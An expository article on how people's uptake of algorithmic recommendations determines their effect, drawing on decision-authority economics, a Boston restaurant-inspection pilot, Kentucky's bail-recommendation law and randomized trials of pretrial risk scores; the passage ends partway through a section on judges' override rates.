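# Algorithms that recommend: whether people follow them and how uptake determines their effect

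## Recommending versus deciding, and how uptake sets a tool's effect

Many of the algorithms that courts, hospitals, employers and public agencies use do not decide anything. The algorithm produces a score, a ranking or a suggested action, and a person then makes the decision. Federal pretrial officers in the United States see a computed risk assessment of a defendant, doctors get prompts from decision support software, and hiring managers get the results of pre-employment tests. (The systems that pick films or posts for a viewer also go by the name of recommenders, but they are a different subject.)

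The effect of a recommendation tool depends on how people respond to it as well as on how well it predicts, as McLaughlin and Spiess argue in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024). A very accurate tool changes nothing if nobody follows it, and a fairly good one can do harm if people follow mainly its mistakes. Yet developers tend to judge such tools by how well they predict, as if every recommendation took effect by itself. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone and people with algorithmic help, in which people with help did best in only 16.

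### Who holds the decision

The same software can be used in four ways. A spam filter decides, filing the message without asking anyone. A bank's fraud system may decide unless a person objects, freezing a card until an employee lifts the freeze. A system that recommends proposes an action ("hire", "detain", "charge $80") that has no force until someone adopts it. A system that only predicts gives a number, such as a 30 percent chance of rearrest, and a person must decide what to do about it. The prediction becomes a recommendation once somebody attaches an action to it, typically by setting a cut-off above which the screen shows "do not release".

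An official who never opens the file accepts by default every output of a system that acts unless someone objects, but accepts none from a system that only recommends.

Economists had a vocabulary for this before anyone needed it for software. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their model has a superior and a subordinate who face a set of projects, and at the outset neither knows what any project is worth. With probability E the superior finds out, and then she picks her own favourite whatever the subordinate proposes. With probability 1 − E she finds out nothing. If the subordinate has found out (probability e), he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because a blind choice of her own could go badly wrong and because his favourite is still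 worth something to her: on average a fraction α of her best payoff B. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

and the subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of cases. Suppose she has time to understand one case in ten, while he understands nine in ten. His proposal then goes through unexamined in 81 percent of cases, though she had the right to overrule every one of them.

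Rubber-stamping is the superior's best response to her own ignorance, not a sign of carelessness. Aghion and Tirole trace that ignorance to ordinary conditions, such as having too many activities to supervise or facing decisions that cannot wait. They also describe contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and his action stands unless the superior objects. Because stopping him has a cost, she intervenes only when the damage would exceed it and lets smaller errors stand.

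Most of this also applies when an algorithm takes the subordinate's place. An algorithm has no career to look after, but its designers chose what it should predict, and α then measures how well that target fits what the user wants. A model that predicts missed court dates, for example, is only partly useful to a judge who mainly fears violence. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, notes that an actor who chooses which hypotheses or alternatives to present can shape a decision without any right to approve it. On this account, human approval is substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and genuinely override; otherwise the checkpoint "risks becoming ceremonial". A separate legal test determines whether the machine would then be treated as having made the decision.

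### Agreement rate and switch rate

How often the final decision matches the recommendation is a poor guide to who has real authority over a stream of decisions, though it is the easiest thing to count.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 800 recommendations match the *unaided decision*, the one the person would have made without the tool. The other 200 differ, and the person adopts the recommendation in 50 of them. Final decisions therefore match recommendations in 850 cases, an *agreement rate* of 85 percent. The *switch rate*, the share of the 200 differing cases in which the person adopts the recommendation, is 25 percent. The remaining 150 cases are *overrides*, final decisions that go against the recommendation. The tool has changed only 50 of the 1,000 decisions, or 5 percent, so someone who saw only the agreement rate might greatly overestimate its effect.

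The agreement rate and the switching rate have different denominators. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), a study of people's confidence in their own judgment when an AI advises them, measures agreement as a share of all decisions and switching as a share of only those where the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that the narrower count is used because a case in which the person and the system agreed from the start doesn't clearly show reliance.

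Agreement rates and switch rates can differ widely. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), Japanese-speaking participants answered 50 prediction questions about income, recidivism or dating, and could revise each answer after seeing an AI's. With a single AI adviser, the agreement rates were similar, at 86 percent for income, 80 for recidivism and 82 for dating, but the switch rates were 54, 33 and 43 percent. Together, the two rates give a rough estimate of how many answers the AI changed, assuming that nobody abandons an answer the AI shares. Under that assumption, the only final disagreements are initial ones that people refused to give up. Initial disagreement was therefore about 30 percent in all three tasks, and the AI changed about 16 percent of answers for income, 10 for recidivism and 14 for dating. These figures are approximate because the published rates are averages over participants.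 The assumption looks safe, because in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) participants whose first answer matched the AI's almost never moved away from it.

Agreement can also rise without any clear change in influence. When *More Isn't Always Better* replaced the single adviser with a panel of five AIs, agreement on the recidivism questions rose to 85 percent, but participants did not switch their answers significantly more often, so the study did not count the change as greater reliance.

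*Uptake* covers two separate steps, consulting a tool and acting on what it recommends. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran an online forecasting game with 69 participants in which AI advice sometimes took an extra action to obtain. Some participants never sought it, and others tried and failed to get it. Measured uptake therefore depends on whether unseen recommendations are counted. If officials open the tool in only half of the 200 differing cases and switch in 50, the switch rate is 50 percent of the recommendations they saw and 25 percent of all the tool produced in those cases. The operations and medical literature mostly uses the term *adherence*, the probability that a person carries out a recommendation, and adherence figures also depend on which recommendations are counted.

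Outside the laboratory, people rarely record what they would have decided without the tool. Researchers can instead run the tool on some cases and record its recommendations without displaying them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) includes this option in its trial design. If decisions match the hidden recommendations 80 percent of the time and the displayed ones 85 percent, then displaying the recommendations moved 5 percent of decisions toward them, provided it moved none away from them. The method cannot identify which decisions changed.

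### What a switch is worth

Changing 5 percent of decisions may be good or bad. The full accounting has three factors:

effect per case = share of cases where the recommendation differs from the unaided decision × switch rate × average gain per switch

In the example, the share is 0.20 and the switch rate is 0.25. To calculate the gain, suppose each decision has two options, only one of them right, so a switch either corrects an error (+1) or introduces one (−1). Suppose also that the recommendation is right in 140 of the 200 cases where it differs from the person's initial choice, and wrong in the other 60. The net gain then depends heavily on which recommendations people follow.

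| How people treat the 200 differing cases | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 140 | 60 | 80 |
| Follow half, at random | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Follow only the right ones | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Follow only the wrong ones | 0 | 60 | −60 |

If people made the 50 switches in the original example at random, they would correct 35 errors and introduce 15, a net gain of 20 in 1,000 cases. The gain would be 50 if they switched only when the recommendation was right, and the loss would be 50 if they switched only when it was wrong. In all three scenarios, the agreement rate is 85 percent and the switch rate is 25 percent.

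*Selective following* means accepting good recommendations more often than bad ones. It usually depends on *private information*, which is facts available to the person but not to the algorithm, such as what a manager learned in conversation with an applicant. People can select imperfectly and still do better than if they followed every recommendation. For example, people who reject all 60 wrong recommendations and accept at least 81 of the 140 right ones do better than people who follow all 200.

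How well do people select in practice? Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks that ran from skin lesions to faked videos. Their model of advice gives right and wrong recommendations separate rates of following. Subtract the person's unaided accuracy from it and what remains is

gain = (share of cases where the person is wrong and the AI right × rate of following right advice) − (share where the person is right and the AI wrong × rate of following wrong advice)

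which is the three-factor formula with the switches sorted by quality. In their data the AI disagreed with the person's first answer and was right in 21 percent of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13 percent. People adopted the right advice 34 percent of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80 percent of the time. Per 1,000 cases that makes about 71 errors corrected and 26 introduced, a net gain of 45. The same number of switches at random would have gained about 23, so people did select, and selection roughly doubled what their switches were worth. But they switched so seldom that simply obeying the AI would have gained 80. (These are rates averaged over quite different datasets, and averages do not multiply exactly. The study's direct estimates of accuracy with and without advice imply a smaller benefit, around 3 percentage points where this sum gives 4.5.)

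*Automation bias* is accepting a wrong recommendation that one would not have chosen unaided. The 26 introduced errors fit that description. *Algorithm aversion* is relying on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants, especially after seeing it err. Rejecting two thirds of the correct advice looks like aversion, but that label may be too strong, since research reviewed by Liu and Sinchaisri shows that people also underweight advice from other people. Experimenters often report these two mistakes as rates. For cases where the user and the AI initially disagree, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures how often users switch to a wrong AI answer (over-reliance) and how often they fail to switch to a right one (under-reliance).

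Whether a tool's owner should want more uptake depends on how often the tool is right when it and its users disagree. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 percent of the time and unaided people 51 percent. People could have gained a good deal by accepting more of the AI's advice, even without telling good advice from bad. On judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people scored 88 percent and the AI 84, so only getting better at spotting the AI's errors would have helped them much.

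Getting people to follow advice more often is also easier than helping them choose which advice to follow, and the two can look alike in a headline figure. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave participants advice from an AI that was right in 75 percent of trials, and varied how much detail came with it. Participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8 percent of trials when they saw only the recommendation, and in 66.9 percent when it came with a breakdown and explanations. The extra detail led people to follow the advice more often but did not help them tell correct advice from flawed advice. Because the AI was usually right, almost any increase in following would improve the score. The same increase would have lowered the score if the AI had usually been wrong when it disagreed with participants.

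All of these calculations count every error equally. When some errors are more serious than others, as with a missed cancer and a needless biopsy, the average gain per switch has to weight each error by its seriousness.

### The same accounting in a trial

Researchers who run randomized trials met this problem in another form, with patients who do not take the drug that the trial assigns to them. Their solution relates the effect of being offered a treatment to the effect of taking it:

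effect of being given the tool = compliance rate × effect on those who comply

The textbook chapter *Framework* reverses the calculation, dividing the effect of assignment (the "intention-to-treat" effect) by the compliance rate to get the effect on compliers. For a recommendation, the compliers are the cases whose decisions change because of the tool, so the compliance rate is the disagreement share times the switch rate, or 5 percent in the running example. If the group with the tool gets 20 more decisions right per 1,000 than the group without it, the effect of being given the tool is 2 percentage points. Dividing by 0.05 gives 40 points per changed decision, which matches 35 corrections less 15 new errors over 50 switches. Dividing by the 85 percent agreement rate instead would give about 2.4 points, which is not the effect per changed decision.

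The division is valid only if, among other things, nobody reacts perversely to the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess list eight ways a manager could respond to "hire", "don't hire" and no recommendation, and sort them into ignoring, complying, defying, and changing one's mind whenever any recommendation appears. They assume that the last two do not occur, which is reasonable for a sensibly designed tool. A more troublesome condition is the exclusion restriction, which requires that the offer affect the outcome only through compliance, so advice must have no influence when people do not follow it.

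A recommendation can affect people who read it but don't follow it, whereas a pill left in its bottle plausibly has no effect. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, participants who stuck to their own answer against the AI's became less confident in it. A less confident doctor may order another test or call a colleague. A tool can also affect a decision when it gives no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish the decision a manager makes with no tool from the one the same manager makes when a tool is running but offers nothing on this applicant. If the tool usually flags bad candidates, the absence of a flag is reassuring.

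Perhaps the most serious problem is that people make less effort when they have a tool, because this affects every case. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model and find that the human's incentive to investigate falls as the AI improves, and people may "fall asleep at the wheel". In a simple version of their model, the person keeps the final say, shares the employer's goals completely, and finds additional effort steadily harder (quadratic disutility). Working alone, this person finds the right project every time. With an AI that finds it half the time, the person's own chance drops to one half, and together they miss it in a quarter of cases, even though the AI never makes a bad recommendation.

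An experiment that asks people for a first answer and then shows them the advice can miss this drop in effort entirely, since people who expect help may already have put less work into the first answer. The compliance formula also gives the wrong result when people pay less attention because they expect advice. In the earlier trial, 50 switches brought a net gain of 20 correct decisions. If reduced attention also led people to get 19 more of the other 950 cases wrong, the tool's measured effect would be one extra correct decision per 1,000 cases. Dividing that by the 5% compliance rate gives a gain of 2 percentage points per switch, although the switches actually improved accuracy by an average of 40 points.

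These influences also change with time. Wang and Baiocchi assume that a tool affects patients only through the doctor's decision (full mediation), but that this decision can depend on every earlier encounter with the tool. They split the overall effect into an immediate effect, on someone who sees the tool for the first time, and a habituation effect, the difference that previous exposure makes. A separate skilling effect compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. If a trial shows the tool to the same doctors throughout, on randomly chosen cases, the tool also changes how they decide the other cases, so the trial can't compare assisted decisions with those of doctors who have never used the tool. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance in their review, 51 dealt with such changes in behavior.

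## Boston restaurant inspectors and two ranking algorithms

Boston wants its health inspectors to visit every restaurant at least twice a year, but they reach only about 40 percent of them. The department tells its 20 to 30 inspectors to go first to the restaurants that pose the greatest risk to public health. Choosing well largely means predicting where the violations are, and the city has years of inspection records to base predictions on.

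In *Crowdsourcing City Government*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2016) describe an open contest they ran with the city and the review site Yelp to find a better prediction method. More than 700 people signed up. The organizers tested the final entries on 364 inspections made after submissions closed. Inspectors found violations worth 3,604 points on those visits, on a scale that gives serious problems more weight. The organizers estimated that the same number of visits would have turned up 50 percent more points if inspectors had used the winning algorithm to choose restaurants, and 32 percent more with the runner-up. These estimates assume that inspectors follow the ranking, but in a pilot the city ran in February and March 2016, inspectors were free to depart from it.

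### The pilot

The pilot had four periods of about two weeks. At the start of each, the head inspector asked all inspectors to rank the restaurants in their own ward (urgent cases, such as mandatory re-inspections, were separate). The city then made a list for each inspector, called a docket, from three sources:

- the inspector's own top choices;
- the top choices of a simple algorithm, which ranked restaurants by their average number of violations at past inspections;
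- the top choices of a complex algorithm, the contest's runner-up, which the city found easier to run in-house than the winner. It was a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it used Yelp reviews and ratings as well as past violations.

The city's data team removed duplicates, shuffled the restaurants and asked inspectors to work down the list. The team called the list a "new way of doing inspections" and said that it had used data to add restaurants likely to have violations, but did not say that algorithms had picked them.

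Inspectors ranked the restaurants themselves before they saw the docket, so the pilot recorded something close to their unaided decisions. Violations counted one point if minor (such as standing water), two if critical (fruit flies) and five if they could directly cause illness (poor refrigeration). In the first draft of the study, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) found that restaurants from the inspectors' own lists averaged 8.19 points. Restaurants from the simple algorithm's list averaged 4.02 points more and those from the complex algorithm's list 4.51 more, roughly equivalent to one additional violation of the most serious kind per visit.

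Yet inspectors visited 61 percent of their own top picks, but only 32 percent of the simple algorithm's and 31 percent of the complex one's. They got to only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the dockets, but lack of time can't explain the gap. The order was random, so an inspector who worked down the list until time ran out would have visited about the same share from each source. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues plotted each inspector's visits separately in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a fuller draft from 2022, and found that nearly all inspectors favored their own picks.

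In the 2022 draft, the complex algorithm beat the simple one by only 0.15 points per inspection. The uncertainty runs from about four points worse to four points better, so the pilot can't show that Yelp data were useless. Other studies give some reason to expect little from Yelp data. Altenburger and Ho, in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry*, found that earlier claims for Yelp's predictive power in Seattle were sensitive to the choice of 612 extreme cases out of roughly 13,000 inspections. A study of New York restaurants, summarized in INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors* (2026), found that reviews contain information about pests and spoiled food, which customers notice, but little about less visible violations.

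### What uneven following cost

If the three lists were equally long, weighting each list's average by the share of it that inspectors visited gives a rough estimate of 10.4 points per inspection. The average would have been 11.0 if inspectors had not favored their own picks and had visited the same share of every list. It would have been 8.2 if they had visited only their own picks, and 12.5 if they had visited only the algorithms' picks. The inspectors therefore got about half of the improvement they could have gained by switching entirely from their own picks to the algorithms'.

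The inspectors also did worse than they would have by following the algorithms at random. In the effect formula, each switch to an algorithm's pick added at least four points, but inspectors switched too rarely.

This calculation treats the lists as separate, but they overlapped. In the 2022 draft, 176 of the 674 top-ranked restaurants appeared on more than one list. These restaurants were also the dirtiest, at about 14.5 points, and inspectors visited only 30 percent of them. The 2022 figures allow a second calculation that counts each restaurant once.

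| How inspectors use their visits | Points per inspection, lists treated as separate (2019 figures) | Points per inspection, each restaurant counted once (2022 figures) |
|---|---|---|
| As they did in the pilot | 10.4 | 9.2 |
| Same share of every list or group | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| Only restaurants that an algorithm picked | 12.5 | 13.0 |

Counting each restaurant once makes the loss larger, at nearly four points per inspection against the last row instead of two.

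On either count, how inspectors used the lists mattered far more than which algorithm produced them, which was the main message of the 2019 draft. Replacing the simple algorithm with the complex one would have raised the average by half a point at most, even if inspectors had followed it completely. By 2022 Glaeser and colleagues were more cautious, and wrote that comparing the gains from better algorithms with those from better management of discretion was beyond the scope of their study.

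The weakest point in the calculation is that nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were. Both versions assume that the algorithms' picks that inspectors skipped were as bad as the ones they visited. But inspectors may have visited the picks they also thought suspicious and skipped those they had reason to think were fine. If the skipped restaurants would have scored about 8.2 points, a third less than the visited ones, inspectors lost nothing by choosing their own picks instead.

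Glaeser and colleagues looked for such selection by checking whether inspectors had mostly visited restaurants near the top of the algorithms' lists. They found little tendency to do so, and the algorithms' advantage was about the same all the way down the lists. This is only partly reassuring, because the algorithms ranked restaurants using only the data they were given. The check would miss selection by an inspector who skipped a restaurant because he knew its new owner had just replaced the refrigerators. Still, selection would have to be strong to eliminate a gap of four points, and inspectors who could spot clean restaurants that well should have put fewer of them on their own lists.

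It is also unclear what the inspectors' own lists measured. In the 2019 draft, the head inspector asked for the order in which restaurants should be inspected. The 2022 draft describes the lists as the order in which inspectors intended to visit them. An intended order is partly a plan for the fortnight and takes convenience into account, so it may understate how well inspectors can predict violations. It would also make the 61 percent less surprising, since people tend to carry out their plans. Glaeser and colleagues reply that inspectors didn't normally plan ahead and so were unlikely to be attached to any particular order.

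### Reasons to skip a restaurant

Finding violations is not an inspector's only job, and an override that finds fewer of them might serve some other purpose.

The reason inspectors gave most often, when city staff asked them afterwards, was distance. The algorithms took no account of travel, and the department encourages inspectors to group visits that are close together. To test this explanation, Glaeser and colleagues compared how far inspectors traveled to their next restaurant with the distance to the nearest algorithm pick that they left unvisited. Often the algorithm pick was closer. (The comparison covers one trip at a time, so it can't rule out that an inspector's choices made sense as a route for the whole day.)

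Overdue inspections don't explain much either. The inspectors' own picks had gone 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 for the simple algorithm's picks and 153 for the complex one's, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The algorithms' picks had slightly more violations at every level of severity, including the most dangerous. Inspectors also did not favor more popular restaurants, where a lapse would affect more customers.

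Concerns about fairness are harder to dismiss. In the 2019 draft, restaurants serving ethnic cuisine made up 54 percent of each algorithm's picks but only 32 percent of the inspectors'. *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* (Altenburger and Ho, 2019) showed that using consumer data to target food inspections can disproportionately harm Asian establishments. Yelp reviews are probably not the main cause of the gap in Boston, though, because the simple algorithm didn't use them and its share was just as high. Past inspection records can also be biased if inspectors have been stricter with some kinds of restaurant.

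In Chicago, critics called the city's inspection model unfair to restaurants because its risk scores depend partly on which group of inspectors makes the visit. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) shares that concern but gives priority to the customers who live nearby. For them, an inspection is a protection as well as a burden, so it isn't obvious that sending more inspectors to ethnic restaurants wrongs the communities that eat there.

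It is unknown whether Boston's inspectors considered any of this. Glaeser and colleagues note that some inspection departments are sensitive about such targeting, but they did not test whether that sensitivity explained the skipped visits. The 2022 draft omits the cuisine figures.

People involved in the pilot said that inspectors had rules of thumb associating violations with chains, seafood restaurants, older businesses and cheaper ones. The inspectors' lists partly fit this. In both drafts they lean towards chains and older restaurants, but the average age of the inspectors' picks is 29 years in one draft and 7 in the other, so only the direction is of much use. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that inspectors skipped the algorithms' picks when these conflicted with such beliefs, but they present the evidence as only suggestive.

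The 2019 draft lists algorithm aversion as a possible cause, but the 2022 draft describes it as unlikely. Inspectors knew that data had gone into the docket but not that an algorithm had chosen restaurants, and the department reported that they were enthusiastic about using data. But they could recognize their own picks on the shuffled list because they had just submitted them. The results are therefore consistent with inspectors preferring their own judgment to anyone else's, and would probably have been similar if a colleague had chosen the extra restaurants. Friendships with owners are also an unlikely explanation, since inspectors change wards every two years and often see a restaurant less than twice a year.

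### From the drafts to the published study

The explanation for the overrides changed between versions of the study. In 2019 Glaeser and colleagues mentioned that inspectors might have other objectives, but tested none. In the 2022 draft, they tested several and concluded that inspectors had overridden the recommendations without serving those objectives any better. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), accepts that inspectors overrode recommendations "partly to consider other organizational objectives", but still reports that the overrides brought no better outcomes. On this account, inspectors were making a deliberate trade-off badly, which calls for a different remedy than stubbornness would. For example, a ranking that took travel into account would remove their most frequent complaint.

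Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments, up from 29 in the 2022 draft, to see whether Boston was unusual. Every department gave its inspectors considerable discretion over whom to visit. In the 2022 draft, which has more detail on the first 29, managers defended discretion mainly by saying that inspectors have information that a computer doesn't, such as that restaurants near a baseball stadium get busier and fall behind on hygiene when the season starts. Two departments added that discretion protects inspectors from burnout, a benefit that counting violations would not measure.

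Seven of the 29 departments used some kind of algorithm. In one of them, 39 percent of 36 inspectors had never used its recommendations, and only four inspectors used them every week. Only 6 percent said the tool was not useful, while 47 percent called it useful or extremely useful and 44 percent were neutral. Most departments without an algorithm thought they lacked the data or the technical skill for one, although all of them kept the inspection records that Boston's simple algorithm needed.

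Boston experimented with targeting for a few more years and then gave it up. Its inspectors went back to the old system, which sets priorities using only the number of inspections each restaurant requires and the complaints that come in.

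## Bail judges and pretrial risk scores

Courts never learn whether a defendant they kept in jail would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released, just as Boston's inspectors never learned what they would have found in the restaurants they skipped. But courts handle thousands of similar cases and often assign judges to them almost at random, which lets researchers estimate much of this missing information.

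After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether and on what terms the defendant can leave jail before trial. The judge can accept a promise to return ("release on own recognizance"), add conditions such as supervision or drug treatment, demand money, or order detention. The legal aim is to ensure the defendant returns to court and to protect the public until then, not to punish. Judges make these decisions for nearly five million jailed defendants a year, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), and many take only minutes. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges, whose bail a judge set at $7,500 in 2018. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose their job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

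Pretrial risk tools are usually simple. The one Kentucky used from March 2011 to mid-2013 assigned points based on twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, a past conviction for escape 3, and the lack of a settled local address 2. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Someone with a pending case, no settled address, a past misdemeanor conviction and a history of drug abuse would score 13. A past felony conviction would raise the score to 14 and change the label from moderate to high. A court officer read the label to the judge over the phone but didn't give the score.

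The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of jurisdictions use, relies on age and criminal history. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local formula turns these into a recommendation, so two counties can give opposite recommendations for defendants with identical scores.

### Kentucky adds recommendations to existing scores

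Most places introduce scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which changed decisions. But Kentucky's judges already had risk levels when a June 2011 state law recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the scores. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

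The legislature could have used the same predictions with a different cut-off, but it chose one far from existing practice. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only about a third of defendants without money bail. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that to match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend release without money bail only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

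Albright studied about 131,000 cases, leaving out offenses for which the same law had police issue citations instead of making arrests. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got "lenient bail" (no money required) rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 percent. The share for high-risk defendants did not rise in the same way. Judges still demanded money in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it, for an agreement rate of only about 46 percent. Among defendants who would otherwise have had to pay, the switch rate was about 22 percent.

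That increase of half is an upper limit on the recommendation's effect, because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which had been optional. To separate these effects, Albright first compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off for high risk. After the law, defendants who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those who scored 14. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because of the "high" label and partly because defendants who scored 14 were more likely to have felony convictions. The recommendation therefore seems to have added 6.2 percentage points, which is about 40 percent of the 16 percent lenient-bail rate among defendants who scored 14.

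Some of those 6.2 points could still come from judges who began using the labels only after the law. The boundary between low and moderate risk helps show how common this was, because the label changes there but the recommendation does not. Being labeled low instead of moderate raised the chance of lenient bail by 9.9 points after the law, and by about 2 points less before it. This suggests that judges had already used the labels in about 80 percent of cases, though the estimate is loose because the 2-point difference could be chance. So about a fifth of the label's effect at the upper cut-off was new. Even if the label had caused the entire earlier gap of 6.5 points, its full effect would be about 8 points, of which 1.6 would be new. The recommendation therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which gives Albright's final range of 30 to 40 percent more lenient decisions for marginal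 cases.

A simpler check gives a similar result. Judges could have learned almost nothing from a "low risk" label for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, but the rate of lenient bail for this group rose by about 15 percentage points.

These effects are on bail decisions, and many people who have to post money do so and go home. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson 2018), the first study of the 2011 law, found that a significant change in how judges set bail produced only a small increase in the number of people released. The change also faded over time as judges returned to their old habits, and missed court dates and pretrial crime rose somewhat. Albright's data end in June 2013, so the two studies are compatible, but the 30 to 40 percent figure covers only the first two years.

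### Protection from blame

A recommendation can change a judge's mind even if the judge already knew the risk level. Albright's explanation starts from the fact that a judge's mistake is visible only when someone the judge released commits a crime. If a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody can ever show that it was a mistake.

In Albright's model, a judge compares two expected costs:

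cost of demanding money = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone

cost of leniency = chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of being blamed for it

Suppose half of the defendants who are required to post cash bail can't, and that being blamed for a defendant's crime is five times as bad for the judge as jailing someone. The judge will then require bail whenever the chance of misconduct exceeds 10 percent. If an official recommendation to release halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent risk is now released without bail, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

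Under the model, if recommendations work only by informing judges about risk, Kentucky's should have had no effect, because judges already had that information. If recommendations reduce the blame judges face for leniency, lenient bail should become more common below the cut-off and stay the same above it, which is what happened. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

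There are similar anecdotes. Judges in New York City have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after someone released on low bail killed people, and part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. The Milwaukee case suggests that a recommendation can also increase the blame on anyone who chooses a more lenient option.

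But the test rules out only the pure information account and doesn't show that judges were trying to avoid blame. The Kentucky recommendation came from a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they ought to do what the legislature wanted. They could also infer from it how much risk the legislature would tolerate, which they couldn't infer from a label like "moderate". McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a more general possibility, in which a recommendation changes decision-makers' preferences as well as their beliefs, and they respond to it too strongly. All of these explanations predict the same jump at the cut-off. The fading that Stevenson found is especially hard to explain by blame avoidance, since the law would presumably have continued to protect judges from blame.

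Judges also differed in how closely they followed the recommendation. In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2023) reported that these differences widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. So a recommendation that treats two groups alike can still favor one of them if the judges who follow it see more of that group.

### Two randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment

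Legislation created Kentucky's experiment unintentionally, but researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, designed one and ran it between 2017 and 2019. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered cases as they came in, and the number determined whether the judge saw the PSA and its recommendation. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the published analyses cover only one judge.

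*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data from a trial on 1,891 first arrests. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Both trials recorded the recommendation in every case but hid it from the judge in about half.

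| Share of decisions | Dane County, hidden | Dane County, shown | Utah, hidden | Utah, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the recommendation (all cases) | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Harsher than a recommendation to release without cash bail | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Releasing without cash bail against the recommendation | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

The judge in Dane County was more lenient than the tool and the Utah judges were much harsher, but showing them the recommendation raised their agreement with the tool by about six percentage points in both places. On net, roughly one in five disagreements became agreements in Dane County, and one in ten in Utah.

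In Dane County, the judge required cash bail less often when the tool recommended against it and more often when the tool recommended it, so the overall share of defendants with cash bail stayed at about 25 percent. In Utah, most changes were toward leniency.

To judge whether the changed decisions were better, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: releasing without cash bail someone who then misbehaves, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it. The records show only the first. But because cases were randomized, both groups contain about the same share of people who would behave if released without cash bail. If the share who are released this way and behave is 2 percentage points higher in one group, the share who face cash bail needlessly must be about 2 points lower in that group. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in needless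 cash bail between the groups, but not the total in either.

The recommendations brought no significant improvement, whether Ben-Michael and colleagues counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge also did not get noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to override. The tool on its own tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who would not have missed court or committed new crimes.

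### How often judges override

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool. The tool recommended detention only for the roughly 16 percent of defendants with the highest score for new arrests. It recommended release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

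Judges overrode 18 percent of the tool's recommendations. They rejected 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. Because the tool rarely recommended detention, the two kinds of override affected similar numbers of people. Judges detained about 10 percent of all defendants against its advice and released about 8 percent against its advice.

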